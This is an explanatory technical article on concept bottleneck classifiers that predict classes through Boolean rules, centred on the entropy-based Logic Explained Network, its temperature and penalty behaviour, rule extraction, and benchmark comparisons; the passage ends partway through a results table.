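# Concept bottleneck models that classify by logical rules, and their mixture-of-experts extensions

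## Concept bottlenecks, linear layers and Boolean rules

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning classifier that works in two steps. It first predicts a set of *concepts*, which are named attributes of the input that a person can recognise, such as "black wing" or "curved beak" for a photograph of a bird. Each concept gets a truth value or a score between 0 and 1. The model then predicts the class, here the bird's species, from the concepts alone. Users can check and correct the concepts, whereas an ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to species with no readable step in between.

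A user who learns that a CBM found a black wing and a straight beak still doesn't know how it got from those concepts to "crow". Most CBMs use a table of numerical weights for that step. A smaller line of research tries to make it readable as Boolean rules, such as "black wing AND NOT curved beak".

### The two-stage model

Researchers were building classifiers of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon beat them on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They write the model as f(g(x)), where the *concept predictor* g turns an image x into k concept scores and the *task predictor* f turns those scores into a class. To build one, they take an existing network, resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and add a training penalty for each neuron that departs from its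 concept's label. Only the training images therefore need concept labels. In their bird experiments, g is Inception-v3, a standard image network, k is 112, and f is a single linear layer.

In an *intervention*, a user replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one at test time and predicts the class again. In an invented example, a crow is photographed in strong sunlight, which makes its glossy wing look pale. The concept predictor gives "grey wing" 0.8, "black wing" 0.2 and "black beak" 0.9, and from these and the other scores the task predictor picks a grey catbird. The user can see that the wing is black, so they set "black wing" to 1 and "grey wing" to 0 and run the task predictor again. This time the crow gets the highest score. The user can correct the wing concepts in isolation because the task predictor receives only the concepts. Some designs add a *side channel*, through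 which the image affects the class without passing through the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to intervene on a single concept in isolation, since the side channel may carry its own evidence about the wing.

There are several ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and never sees a predicted one until test time. In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising one sum over the training images i and concepts j:

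Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

Here L_Y measures the error on the class label y, L_C measures the error on a concept label c, and λ sets how much the concept error counts. As λ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts, and as λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

On birds, Koh and colleagues measured species errors of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for the same network without the concept penalty. The average concept error was about 3% for all three. Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy by letting the species task reshape the concept scores. This makes leakage possible, meaning that the scores can carry class information beyond what the concepts mean. The bottleneck can also reduce errors when backgrounds change. When the team pasted each species onto its own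 kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the standard network misclassified 62.7% of images and the jointly trained CBM 48.2%.

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced the human with an oracle that looks up the true value of each concept. The oracle corrected related concepts together, for example all wing colours at once, and only where the part was visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. Independent models responded best. One likely reason is that f reads unbounded scores (logits) in the sequential and joint models, so the experimenters could not simply write in a 0 or a 1 and used the 5th or 95th percentile of the training values instead. When they fed f probabilities, the joint model responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9%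 to 22.4%. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the oracle makes no mistakes and its values rest on the assumption that all birds of a species look alike.

### What a linear layer shows, and what it cannot express

A linear task predictor scores each class by multiplying every concept score by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. It then picks the class with the highest score. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard model connects every concept to every class. With 112 concepts and 200 species, that requires 22,400 weights. Each weight has a plain meaning. If "black wing" has a weight of 2 for crow, a full "black wing" score adds 2 points to crow, whatever else is in the picture.

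That last clause is the limitation. A concept cannot count in favour of a class when a second concept is absent and against it when the second is present. The smallest example is *exclusive OR* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Imagine a species whose members have either a spotted breast (a) or a striped tail (b) but never both, while birds with both marks or neither belong to some other species. Suppose a linear layer predicts the first species whenever w₁a + w₂b + t is greater than zero, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant t. It then has to satisfy four inequalities:

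| Spotted breast (a) | Striped tail (b) | Member of the species? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | t ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + t > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + t > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + t ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t > 0, and adding the two "no" lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t ≤ 0. Both can't be true, so no weights work. Comparing the scores of the two species doesn't help, because the difference between two linear scores is itself linear. (Three linear scores can sort all four cases if birds with neither mark are one species, birds with both marks are another, and birds with exactly one mark are a third.) *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) cites this old result as a limitation of logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single linear layer used for classification.

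One way around this is to add hidden layers to the task predictor. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as f for their other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts. Replacing it with a linear layer left accuracy about the same but made interventions less effective, and they could not explain why. However, hidden layers bring back the opacity that the bottleneck was supposed to remove.

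Linear layers are still the norm. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey more than 100 works on CBMs. They call linear layers "by far" the most popular task predictor and describe more advanced reasoning modules as rare. Their table lists six of 108 works as having a symbolic predictor, the category that covers logical rules. This slightly undercounts rule-based models, because the table omits the entropy-based network of Barbiero and colleagues and the mixture of interpretable experts that Ghosh and colleagues published in 2023. Even with those added, rule-based task predictors are a small minority.

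### From a truth table to a rule

Boolean logic applies three operations to statements that are either true (1) or false (0). *a AND b*, written a ∧ b, is true when both statements are true. *a OR b*, written a ∨ b, is true when at least one is. *NOT a*, written ¬a, is true when a is false. A *truth table* lists the output for every combination of inputs, as the first three columns of the table above do for exclusive OR.

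Any truth table with at least one true row converts into a formula by a mechanical recipe. Keep only the rows whose output is 1. For each of them, join all the inputs with AND, putting NOT in front of those that are 0. Then join the resulting pieces with OR. In the exclusive-OR table two rows survive. The row with a = 1 and b = 0 gives a ∧ ¬b, the row with a = 0 and b = 1 gives ¬a ∧ b, and the whole formula is

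(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b)

or, in words, "spotted breast and no striped tail, or striped tail and no spotted breast". A formula of this shape, an OR of ANDs of concepts or negated concepts, is in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF). Since every Boolean function has one, rules in DNF have no blind spot like the one that exclusive OR exposes in linear layers.

Another drawback of Boolean rules is that someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the concept predictor's scores into the zeros and ones a truth table needs. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.5 in its exclusive-OR example, so the scores (0.2, 0.7) become (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.3) become (1, 0). The cut-off discards how high or low each score is. Barbiero and colleagues point out that (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1), even though a network could treat them differently. The cut-off also makes NOT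 ambiguous. Knab and colleagues observe that a low concept score may mean that the evidence is weak, that the concept is definitely absent, or that nobody can tell whether it is present. A rule containing "NOT red wing" therefore accepts both a bird with a black wing and a bird whose wing is hidden behind a branch.

Size is also a problem, because a truth table doubles with each added concept. A table for 112 concepts would have about 5 × 10³³ rows. Rule-extracting systems therefore keep only a few concepts per class and only the rows that occur in the data. Standard algorithms can then shorten the formula. The example in both papers is (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose), which reduces to "nose".

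Both Barbiero and colleagues and Ciravegna and colleagues describe their output as *first-order logic*, which can mislead a reader who knows the term. The logic of AND, OR and NOT over whole statements is *propositional* logic. First-order logic adds variables that stand for objects, predicates that can relate several objects to each other, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Ciravegna and colleagues start from a propositional formula, read each concept as a property of the input x, and put a single "for all" in front:

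for all x: crow(x) ↔ black wing(x) ∧ ¬curved beak(x)

The double arrow means "exactly when". Ciravegna and colleagues also define one-way versions, in which the class implies the formula or the formula implies the class, but they used the two-way form in all their supervised experiments. The rule is formally a first-order sentence, but without the quantifier it is a propositional rule, checked on one input at a time. It cannot relate two objects or two parts of the same bird, so "the wing is darker than the tail" would have to be supplied as a ready-made concept. The formula comes from a finite sample, so the "for all" rests on an assumption, which Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge, that the formula also holds for combinations of concepts missing from the sample.

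### How researchers score a rule

Barbiero and colleagues define measures of a rule's quality. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the rule gives the same output as the model it explains. *Rule accuracy*, which they call explanation accuracy, compares the rule's output with the true labels. *Rule length*, which they call complexity, is the number of terms in the rule when it is written in DNF. If each appearance of a concept, negated or not, counts as one term, the exclusive-OR rule above has length four. They estimate that a layperson can handle at most about nine terms, based on psychological research on short-term memory rather than on a test with people reading rules.

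A rule can have high fidelity and very low accuracy, or the reverse. In an invented example, a model is meant to recognise crows, and there are two candidate rules to explain it. Rule A is "black wing", and rule B is "black wing AND NOT curved beak".

| Photo | Black wing | Curved beak | Really a crow | Model predicts crow | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
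| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule A matches the model on all eight photographs and the true labels on five, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 62.5%. Rule B has 62.5% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Rule B is better for identifying crows, but Rule A is better for understanding why the model mistakes other black birds for crows, because it shows the fault that Rule B would hide. A paper that reports only how well its rules fit the true labels has therefore not shown that they explain the model.

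Plain accuracy is also misleading when there are many classes. If 200 species are equally common, a rule that rejects every image is right 99.5% of the time for any one species. Barbiero and colleagues therefore compute rule accuracy as an F1 score, averaged over the classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images the rule accepts that belong to the class) and recall (the share of images in the class that the rule accepts). This empty rule has an F1 of zero. Rule A has a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.57. Fidelity has no such correction. If we measure it separately for each species, the empty rule would agree with a reasonable model on almost every image, so 99% fidelity on a 200-class task is less impressive than it sounds.

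### The CUB-200 bird dataset

Researchers have tested most of the systems in this field on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200). It contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and each photograph has yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowd worker, not a bird expert, labelled each photograph and recorded how certain they were of each label. The labels are noisy, and Koh and colleagues mention workers who disagreed over whether birds of one species had red or rufous bellies.

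Their remedy was a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wing". They also cut the 312 attributes to 112, and many later papers use their version. The vote removes noise, but it also removes real differences between males and females or between young and adult birds, and it assigns concepts to photographs where they aren't visible. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels agree with the per-photograph labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on just 84% when they counted only labels that workers marked as definite. The usual evaluation, which uses the species-level labels, would therefore give a nearly perfect score to a concept predictor that recognised the species and output its typical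 attributes, but a mediocre score to one that correctly identified what is visible in each photograph.

In the same audit, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-photograph concept labels alone, without the images. The best classifier named the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs, while widely used CBMs have reported accuracies above 70%. They do not treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, since the labels contain errors and an image can show degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label misses. Still, the gap is wide enough that high accuracy on CUB is weak evidence that a model relies on the concepts to identify species.

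Species-level labels also mean that, despite the exclusive-OR limit, a linear layer given correct concepts can separate this dataset's 200 species as well as any rule could. After the vote, every photograph of a species carries the same list of zeros and ones, and the lists differ between species, so each species occupies a single row of the truth table. A linear layer can pick out any single row by giving a weight of +1 to each concept present in it and −1 to each absent concept, so that only that row reaches the top score. The remaining advantage of rules on this benchmark is mostly legibility, because a rule can describe each species with a handful of concepts instead of 112 weights.

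## The entropy-based network of Barbiero et al.: how it learns few concepts and yields a rule

The entropy-based network of Barbiero and colleagues is a small neural network that predicts a class from concept scores. During training, it selects a handful of concepts to describe each class, such as a bird species. Its first layer learns how much each concept counts for each class, and a penalty in the training loss favours relying on few of them. After training, a separate procedure runs data through the network and produces a DNF rule for each class.

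### The psi network and its relatives

Several of the same researchers had published an earlier design, the *psi network*, in 2020. They wanted every neuron to be readable as a Boolean formula, and Ciravegna and colleagues describe the constraints this required. All neurons use a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that each output can be read as a truth value. An L1 penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values, drives unneeded weights in every layer towards zero. Halfway through training, the procedure deletes the smallest weights entering each neuron until only a fixed number remain, usually between two and nine. The remaining weights readjust during the rest of training.

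A neuron with four inputs has a truth table of only 16 rows, which is easy to convert into a formula. The extraction procedure converts each neuron's table, then substitutes the formulas into one another until only the original concepts appear in them. For exclusive OR, one hidden neuron can learn ¬a ∧ b, another can learn a ∧ ¬b, and the output neuron joins the two with OR.

Pruning this heavy limits what the network can learn, and Ciravegna and colleagues call psi networks hard to train and unsuitable for complex tasks. The pruning also doesn't guarantee a short rule, because it limits the inputs to each neuron, not the number of concepts in the final formula. When Barbiero and colleagues ran psi networks on birds, they used hidden layers of ten and five neurons and allowed four inputs per neuron. A rule from such a network can involve up to 40 concepts, because all ten neurons in the first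 hidden layer may affect the output and each may have four different concepts as inputs.

Ciravegna and colleagues placed the psi network in a wider family, which they call *Logic Explained Networks* (LENs). A LEN is a neural network whose inputs are concept scores between 0 and 1, whose outputs lie in the same range, and whose training or pruning makes each output depend on few concepts. A LEN can serve as the task predictor of a CBM, but it can also learn to imitate another classifier in order to explain it, or group unlabelled data into clusters and describe each cluster with a formula. Ciravegna and colleagues present three ready-made members, which differ mainly in what they prune:

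| Network | What it prunes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psi | Weights entering every neuron | Every neuron has a formula, but the network learns poorly |
| Mu | Whole concepts, at the input | The network as a whole has a formula, but its hidden neurons don't |
| ReLU | Nothing permanently; the extraction picks the most important concepts for each input | The network keeps its full capacity, but rules can differ widely between inputs of one class |

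(ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.)

The entropy-based network is another Logic Explained Network (LEN). Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) offer it alongside the psi and ReLU networks in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) calls it E-LEN and defines it as a LEN whose first layer is an entropy layer.

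The entropy layer is most similar to the mu network, which measures the size of the weights leaving each concept, divides by the largest size, and deletes every concept that scores below 0.5. A single mu network keeps the same concepts for all its outputs, so Ciravegna and colleagues train a separate one per class when the classes need different concepts. The entropy layer also divides by a maximum and uses a cut-off of 0.5, but it keeps every concept in the network and scales each one by a factor learned together with the rest of the network.

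### The entropy layer, step by step

Each class has its own copy of the entropy layer, called a head. Suppose a head receives k concept scores, c₁ to cₖ, and passes its results to n hidden neurons. Concept j then has n weights, one for each neuron.

The head first measures how strongly each concept connects to the hidden neurons. It uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the concept's weights:

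γⱼ = |w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + … + |wₙⱼ|

The absolute values matter because a concept can raise the input to one hidden neuron and lower the input to another. For example, a small network can compute the exclusive OR of concepts a and b by adding the outputs of two hidden neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). The weights of concept a are then 1 and −1. Their sum is 0, which would make the concept look useless, but their L1 norm is 2.

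Next, a *softmax* turns the norms into shares that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / [ exp(γ₁/τ) + … + exp(γₖ/τ) ]

The user sets the constant τ, called the *temperature*. At a very high temperature all concepts get nearly equal shares, and at a very low one the concept with the largest norm gets almost all of the total. Because that total is fixed, one concept's share can grow only if others shrink.

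With a hundred concepts most shares are tiny, and multiplying the concept scores by them would shrink the inputs to almost nothing. The head therefore divides every share by the largest one, so that the leading concept always gets exactly 1. This report of each concept's standing, its *rescaled relevance*, is

ρⱼ = αⱼ / max(α₁, …, αₖ)

Finally, the head multiplies each concept score by its rescaled relevance and applies an ordinary linear layer with the same weights W and a list of constants b:

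h = W(ρ₁c₁, …, ρₖcₖ) + b

The weights therefore set each concept's relevance and also carry the scaled score to the hidden neurons. Once training ends, the relevances are fixed numbers that don't depend on the photograph, so the entropy layer on its own is still linear and could not solve exclusive OR. The ReLUs and further layers after it add the nonlinearity needed for that.

As an invented example, take a crow head with two hidden neurons, three concepts, constants of zero and a temperature of 0.7:

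| Concept | Weights | Norm γ | Share α | Rescaled relevance ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 1.8, −1.2 | 3 | 0.565 | 1 |
| Curved beak | −1.6, 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.425 | 0.75 |
| Long tail | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

Suppose a photograph has concept scores of 0.9 for black wing, 0.2 for curved beak and 0.8 for long tail. Scaling turns them into 0.9, 0.15 and about 0.01. The first hidden neuron receives 1.8 × 0.9 − 1.6 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.01, which is about 1.38, and the second receives about −0.90, which a ReLU sets to zero. Long tail has a high score but contributes only about 0.001 to the first neuron. The remaining layers turn the hidden values into a single output for "crow". The other heads do the same for their species, and the network predicts the species with the highest output.

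The small neural network makes the prediction, and none of the steps so far uses a rule. The network is no simpler than the linear layer of a standard CBM, so any gain in readability has to come from the extracted rule. To classify birds, Barbiero and colleagues used 108 concepts, 200 classes and ten hidden neurons per class. That implies about 216,000 weights in the entropy layer, ten times as many as a linear layer would need for the same concepts.

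Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless call the network explainable by design. They contrast it with *post-hoc* methods, which try to explain a finished classifier, whereas their layer and penalty shape the network during training so that a short rule can describe it. The difference is real, but the network and the rule can disagree because only the rule uses rounded scores. In *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024) cite a lack of fidelity in existing methods as a reason for their design, which restricts a layer to positive weights so that it can be read as rules.

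### How the temperature decides what enters the rule

A concept can appear in the rule only if its rescaled relevance is at least 0.5. In the crow example, "black wing" and "curved beak" pass at a temperature of 0.7, but "long tail" does not. With the same weights and a temperature of 5, the three relevances become 1, 0.96 and 0.57, so "long tail" passes too.

A general condition follows from the formulas. The sum in the softmax is the same for every concept, so it cancels when the head divides by the largest share:

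ρⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / exp(γₘₐₓ/τ) = exp( −(γₘₐₓ − γⱼ)/τ )

Here γₘₐₓ is the largest norm. The expression is at least 0.5 when (γₘₐₓ − γⱼ)/τ is at most ln 2, or about 0.693. A concept therefore stays if its norm is at most 0.693τ below the largest norm, where τ is the temperature. This margin is 0.49 at τ = 0.7 and 3.47 at τ = 5.

A concept's rescaled relevance depends on the difference between its norm and the largest norm, not on their ratio. If training multiplied all the weights in the crow example by ten, the norms would be 30, 28 and 2. "Curved beak" would still have 93% of the leading concept's norm, so the mu network's test, which compares ratios, would keep it. At a temperature of 0.7, however, its rescaled relevance would fall from 0.75 to 0.06, and the concept would drop out of the rule. Larger weights alone can therefore make a network more selective.

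At high temperatures, the largest norm can be smaller than the margin, and every concept then meets the condition, even one whose weights are all zero. This happens for the crow head at a temperature of 5, where the largest norm is 3 and the margin is 3.47. A concept with zero weights has no effect on the network's prediction, but it can still enter the rule unless a later simplification removes it.

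Barbiero and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 to classify birds and to predict the survival of intensive-care patients, and 5 to tell electoral democracies from other regimes and odd digits from even ones. The default in PyTorch Explain's *Logic layers* documentation is 0.6. They chose the settings for each dataset by searching on validation data for high accuracy in both the network and its rules, so short rules were not an explicit goal.

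They also used the democracy data to test how sensitive the results are to the temperature and the strength of the entropy penalty. Across temperatures of 4, 5 and 6 and four penalty strengths, the average rule length varied between 1.6 and 3.3 terms with no steady trend, and the network's accuracy barely changed. They conclude that these settings have minor effects. That holds for the range they tried, but the margin varied only from 2.8 to 4.2, so the results are little evidence of what would happen at a margin of 0.7.

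### The entropy penalty, and why not L1

The softmax lets concepts differ in relevance but does not force them to. The pressure to use few concepts comes from a term that Barbiero and colleagues add to the training loss. *Entropy* measures how evenly a set of shares is spread:

H(α) = −( α₁ log α₁ + … + αₖ log αₖ )

It is zero when one concept holds the entire share and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k concepts have equal shares. In the crow example it is 0.73 at a temperature of 0.7 and 1.07 at a temperature of 5, where the maximum for three concepts is 1.10. The full loss adds up the entropies of all r heads:

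loss = L(f, y) + λ [ H(α¹) + … + H(αʳ) ]

L is the usual classification error (cross-entropy), f is the network's prediction, y is the true label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty alone would reduce every class to a single concept, and only the classification error keeps more of them. In exclusive OR, for example, two equally relevant concepts have an entropy of log 2, which adds 0.69λ to a head's loss. Without one of them, the network could do no better than chance, with a cross-entropy of 0.69 per example. Keeping both therefore gives a lower loss for any λ below about 1, and Barbiero and colleagues used far smaller values.

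They set λ to 10⁻³ for the patients, 10⁻⁴ for birds, 10⁻⁵ for democracies and 10⁻⁷ for digits. For birds, even 200 heads with equal shares would add only about 0.09 to the loss, compared with a cross-entropy of 5.3 for a model that guesses among 200 species. For digits, the penalty can never exceed 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it is practically switched off. The temperature for digits was also high, and the resulting rules for odd and even mention all ten digits in every AND. The layer also works without the penalty. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* uses the layer to explain networks that classify graphs, and removes the penalty because the rest of its design already tends to activate one concept at a time.

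Barbiero and colleagues argue that an L1 penalty, the more familiar way to encourage sparsity and the one used in the psi network, does not sufficiently discourage the use of concepts unrelated to the class. They support this with a toy dataset of eight rows and four true-or-false features, x₁ to x₄. The target y is the exclusive OR of x₁ and x₂, and the target z is x₃ OR x₄. The negations of y and z are two more classes. Whenever x₁ or x₂ is true, x₃ and x₄ are both false, and vice versa.

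They trained three networks on it, each with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, for 18,000 passes through the data:

| First layer | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | L1 | Some weights vanished, but the weights didn't show which features mattered for which class |
| Entropy layer | L1 | The relevances were much easier to read, but x₃ had a relevance of about 0.99 for y |
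| Entropy layer | Entropy | The relevances singled out the right features, and the extracted rules matched the true formulas |

The formulas suggest a reason for the failure in the middle row. An L1 penalty grows by the same amount for every unit of weight, so it shrinks all the norms together. The relevances depend on the gaps between norms, which are small when all the norms are small. If every norm reached zero, every concept would have a rescaled relevance of exactly 1. Entropy depends only on the gaps, so adding the same amount to every norm leaves it unchanged, and lowering it requires widening the gap between the norms of the leading concepts and the rest.

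This is a good argument for pairing the entropy layer with an entropy penalty, but it rests on an experiment with one tiny dataset. Barbiero and colleagues also state the temperature (0.3) only for the network with the entropy penalty, so the two entropy-layer networks may have differed in more than the penalty. They describe the features that L1 failed to remove as uncorrelated with the class, which isn't quite true of x₃. In their data, y is false whenever x₃ is true, but true in two of the six rows where x₃ is false. So x₃ carries some information about y, but it is redundant once x₁ and x₂ are known. The result is therefore better read as showing that the entropy penalty removes redundant concepts, which is arguably more useful for a dataset like CUB, where many attributes overlap.

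Their comparisons on real data don't settle the question, because they compare the entropy-based network with the psi network, which differs in its activation functions and pruning as well as its penalty.

### Extracting the rule

The extraction starts once the network is trained. For each class, it goes through a set of examples and rounds each example's concept scores to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5, keeping only the concepts whose rescaled relevance passed the threshold. It rounds the network's output for the class in the same way. Barbiero and colleagues call the resulting table an *empirical truth table*. Unlike a textbook truth table, it can repeat rows, and it lacks any combination that never occurred in the data. Its output column holds the network's answers rather than the true labels, so the table describes what the network did.

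Suppose that the crow head ran at a temperature of 5 and so kept all three concepts, and that 147 photographs produced this table:

| Black wing | Curved beak | Long tail | Network's answer | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | crow | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | crow | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | crow | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | not crow | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | not crow | 60 |

Each row with the answer "crow" becomes one AND, which also explains each photograph in that row. The top row gives "black wing AND NOT curved beak AND long tail". The number of photographs an AND covers is its *support*.

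The procedure then ranks the ANDs by support and joins them with OR, one at a time, for as long as each addition improves the rule's accuracy on validation data. It begins with the AND that covers 40 photographs. Adding the one that covers 15 lets the rule recognise short-tailed crows, so accuracy rises and the addition stays. The remaining AND covers two grey catbirds that the network mistook for crows. Accepting birds like these would not improve accuracy, so the procedure leaves the AND out. The rule is now

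(black wing ∧ ¬curved beak ∧ long tail) ∨ (black wing ∧ ¬curved beak ∧ ¬long tail)

The *Quine-McCluskey algorithm*, a standard method from the 1950s, can shorten such a formula without changing its meaning. It repeatedly merges ANDs that differ in only one concept and then looks for the smallest set of merged ANDs that covers the same rows. Here the two ANDs differ only in the tail, so they merge into

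black wing ∧ ¬curved beak

"Long tail" slipped through the relevance cut-off at the high temperature, and the simplification has removed it.

The ranking step keeps outliers out of the rule. Ciravegna and colleagues describe the alternative as a kind of overfitting, in which the rule gains an extra AND term for each outlier. However, the procedure tests each addition by the rule's accuracy on the true labels, not its agreement with the network. In the example, the network classifies the two catbirds as crows and the rule doesn't, so the rule is more accurate than the network but less faithful to it. The rule also classifies any combination missing from the table as "not crow", whatever the network would predict.

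The printed rule also depends on the extraction settings, so two people could extract different rules from the same trained network. According to PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs*, the function that explains a single class combines three ANDs by default, while the one that explains all classes at once allows up to 1,000. Users can also cap the number of concepts in an AND and turn on simplification, which is off by default.

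### Exclusive OR with 100 irrelevant inputs

The library's own page, PyTorch Explain, demonstrates the whole process on exclusive OR. The data consist of the four combinations of two concepts, f₁ and f₂, each followed by 100 further inputs that are always zero. (The version in the appendix of Barbiero and colleagues has one more column of zeros.) The network has an entropy layer that feeds ten neurons, then a layer of four neurons, then one output per class. It trains for 2,001 passes with λ set to 10⁻⁴. The extracted rule for the "true" class is

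(f₁ ∧ ¬f₂) ∨ (f₂ ∧ ¬f₁)

This is the correct formula, with an accuracy of 100% and a length of four.

If the relevance cut-off had kept the extra inputs, each AND would contain up to 100 useless NOTs, because those inputs are false in every row. Simplifying the formula could not have removed the NOTs, since no two rows differ in those inputs. Since the rule is short, the extra inputs' norms must have been smaller than those of f₁ and f₂ by more than the margin, which is 0.42 at the library's default temperature.

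The test is still an easy one. An input that is always zero contributes nothing to any hidden neuron, so the network gains nothing by relying on it, and the 100% accuracy was measured on the same four rows used for training. Bird attributes are harder because they vary and overlap. If nearly every species with a yellow breast also has a yellow belly, the network can use either concept, and the entropy penalty favours keeping only one. Which one it keeps may depend on the random initial weights, so a rule that omits "yellow belly" is not evidence that the belly is irrelevant to the species.

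## What the entropy-based network achieved on four datasets

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy-based network on four classification tasks and published the results in 2022.

| Dataset | Concepts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 90 medical features of intensive-care patients | Recovery or death |
| V-Dem | 82 indices of a country's political system | Electoral democracy or not |
| MNIST | The ten digits | Odd or even |
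| CUB-200 | 108 bird attributes | One of 200 species |

MIMIC-II contains the records of 32,536 patients. Its features are already readable, so the team needed no concept predictor and only had to cut continuous measurements into categories such as "high age". V-Dem covers 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. One network predicts the 82 indices from 483 more detailed indicators, such as media bias and party bans, and another predicts the type of regime from the indices. The rules describe only the step from indices to regime. For the digit and bird datasets, the image network ResNet10 supplies the concept scores.

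Three of the competitors also produce rules. A *decision tree* sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. A *Bayesian rule list* is an ordered list of if-then rules, which an algorithm selects from a pool of frequent patterns. The psi network is the older design with a formula for every neuron. The other two, a plain neural network and a *random forest* (many decision trees that vote), are black boxes, and comparing against them shows how much accuracy a readable model loses. All results are averages from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and trains each model five times, holding back a different part for testing each time.

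### Accuracy of the network

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each model classified correctly. The figures for rule lists and psi networks come from Ciravegna and colleagues, who report the same baselines.

| Dataset | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Rule list | Psi network | Plain network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05 | 77.53 | 76.40 | 77.19 | 77.81 | 78.88 |
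| V-Dem | 94.51 | 85.61 | 91.23 | 89.78 | 94.53 | 93.08 |
| MNIST | 99.81 | 99.75 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 99.72 | 99.96 |
| CUB-200 | 92.95 | 81.62 | 90.79 | 91.92 | 93.10 | 91.88 |

The entropy-based network matches the plain network on every task, so the entropy layer seems to lose almost no accuracy. It clearly beats the other rule-producing models only on V-Dem, though on birds it also clearly beats trees. On MIMIC-II, all six models score within 3 points of each other, with standard errors of 1 to 2.5 points, so their ranking means little. MNIST doesn't distinguish the models either, because a digit's identity determines whether it is odd or even, which leaves the task predictor almost nothing to learn.

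It is unclear what the error bars measure. Barbiero and colleagues describe them as standard errors over five folds, but Ciravegna and colleagues report identical values for the trees and call them standard deviations over ten folds (five for the bird dataset).

The competitors also had less favourable conditions. Barbiero and colleagues limited the trees to five successive tests on the two-class tasks and 30 on birds, to keep their rules comparable in length. The nine-point lead on V-Dem is therefore over shallow trees, and the random forest, using the same 82 indices, came within 1.5 points of the entropy-based network. The team tuned the entropy-based network but ran the rule lists with their software's default settings, because tuning them would have taken too long.

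All the bird figures are surprisingly high. The ResNet10 that Barbiero and colleagues trained from scratch classified 93.10% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 82.5% for the standard network of Koh and colleagues, a much larger Inception-v3. Cross-validation left Barbiero and colleagues 80% of the photographs for training, which may explain part of the gap. They don't state whether they retrained the ResNet for every fold. If its training included the test photographs, every bird figure in the table would be too high. Later researchers measured a lower accuracy for the entropy-based network on this dataset. The comparison between task predictors is less affected, since they all use scores from the same concept predictor.

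### Accuracy and length of the rules

Each cell below gives the accuracy of the rules (the mean F1 score, in percent) followed by their average length in terms.

| Dataset | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Rule list | Psi network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 66.93 / 3.50 | 69.15 / 66.60 | 70.59 / 57.70 | 49.51 / 20.60 |
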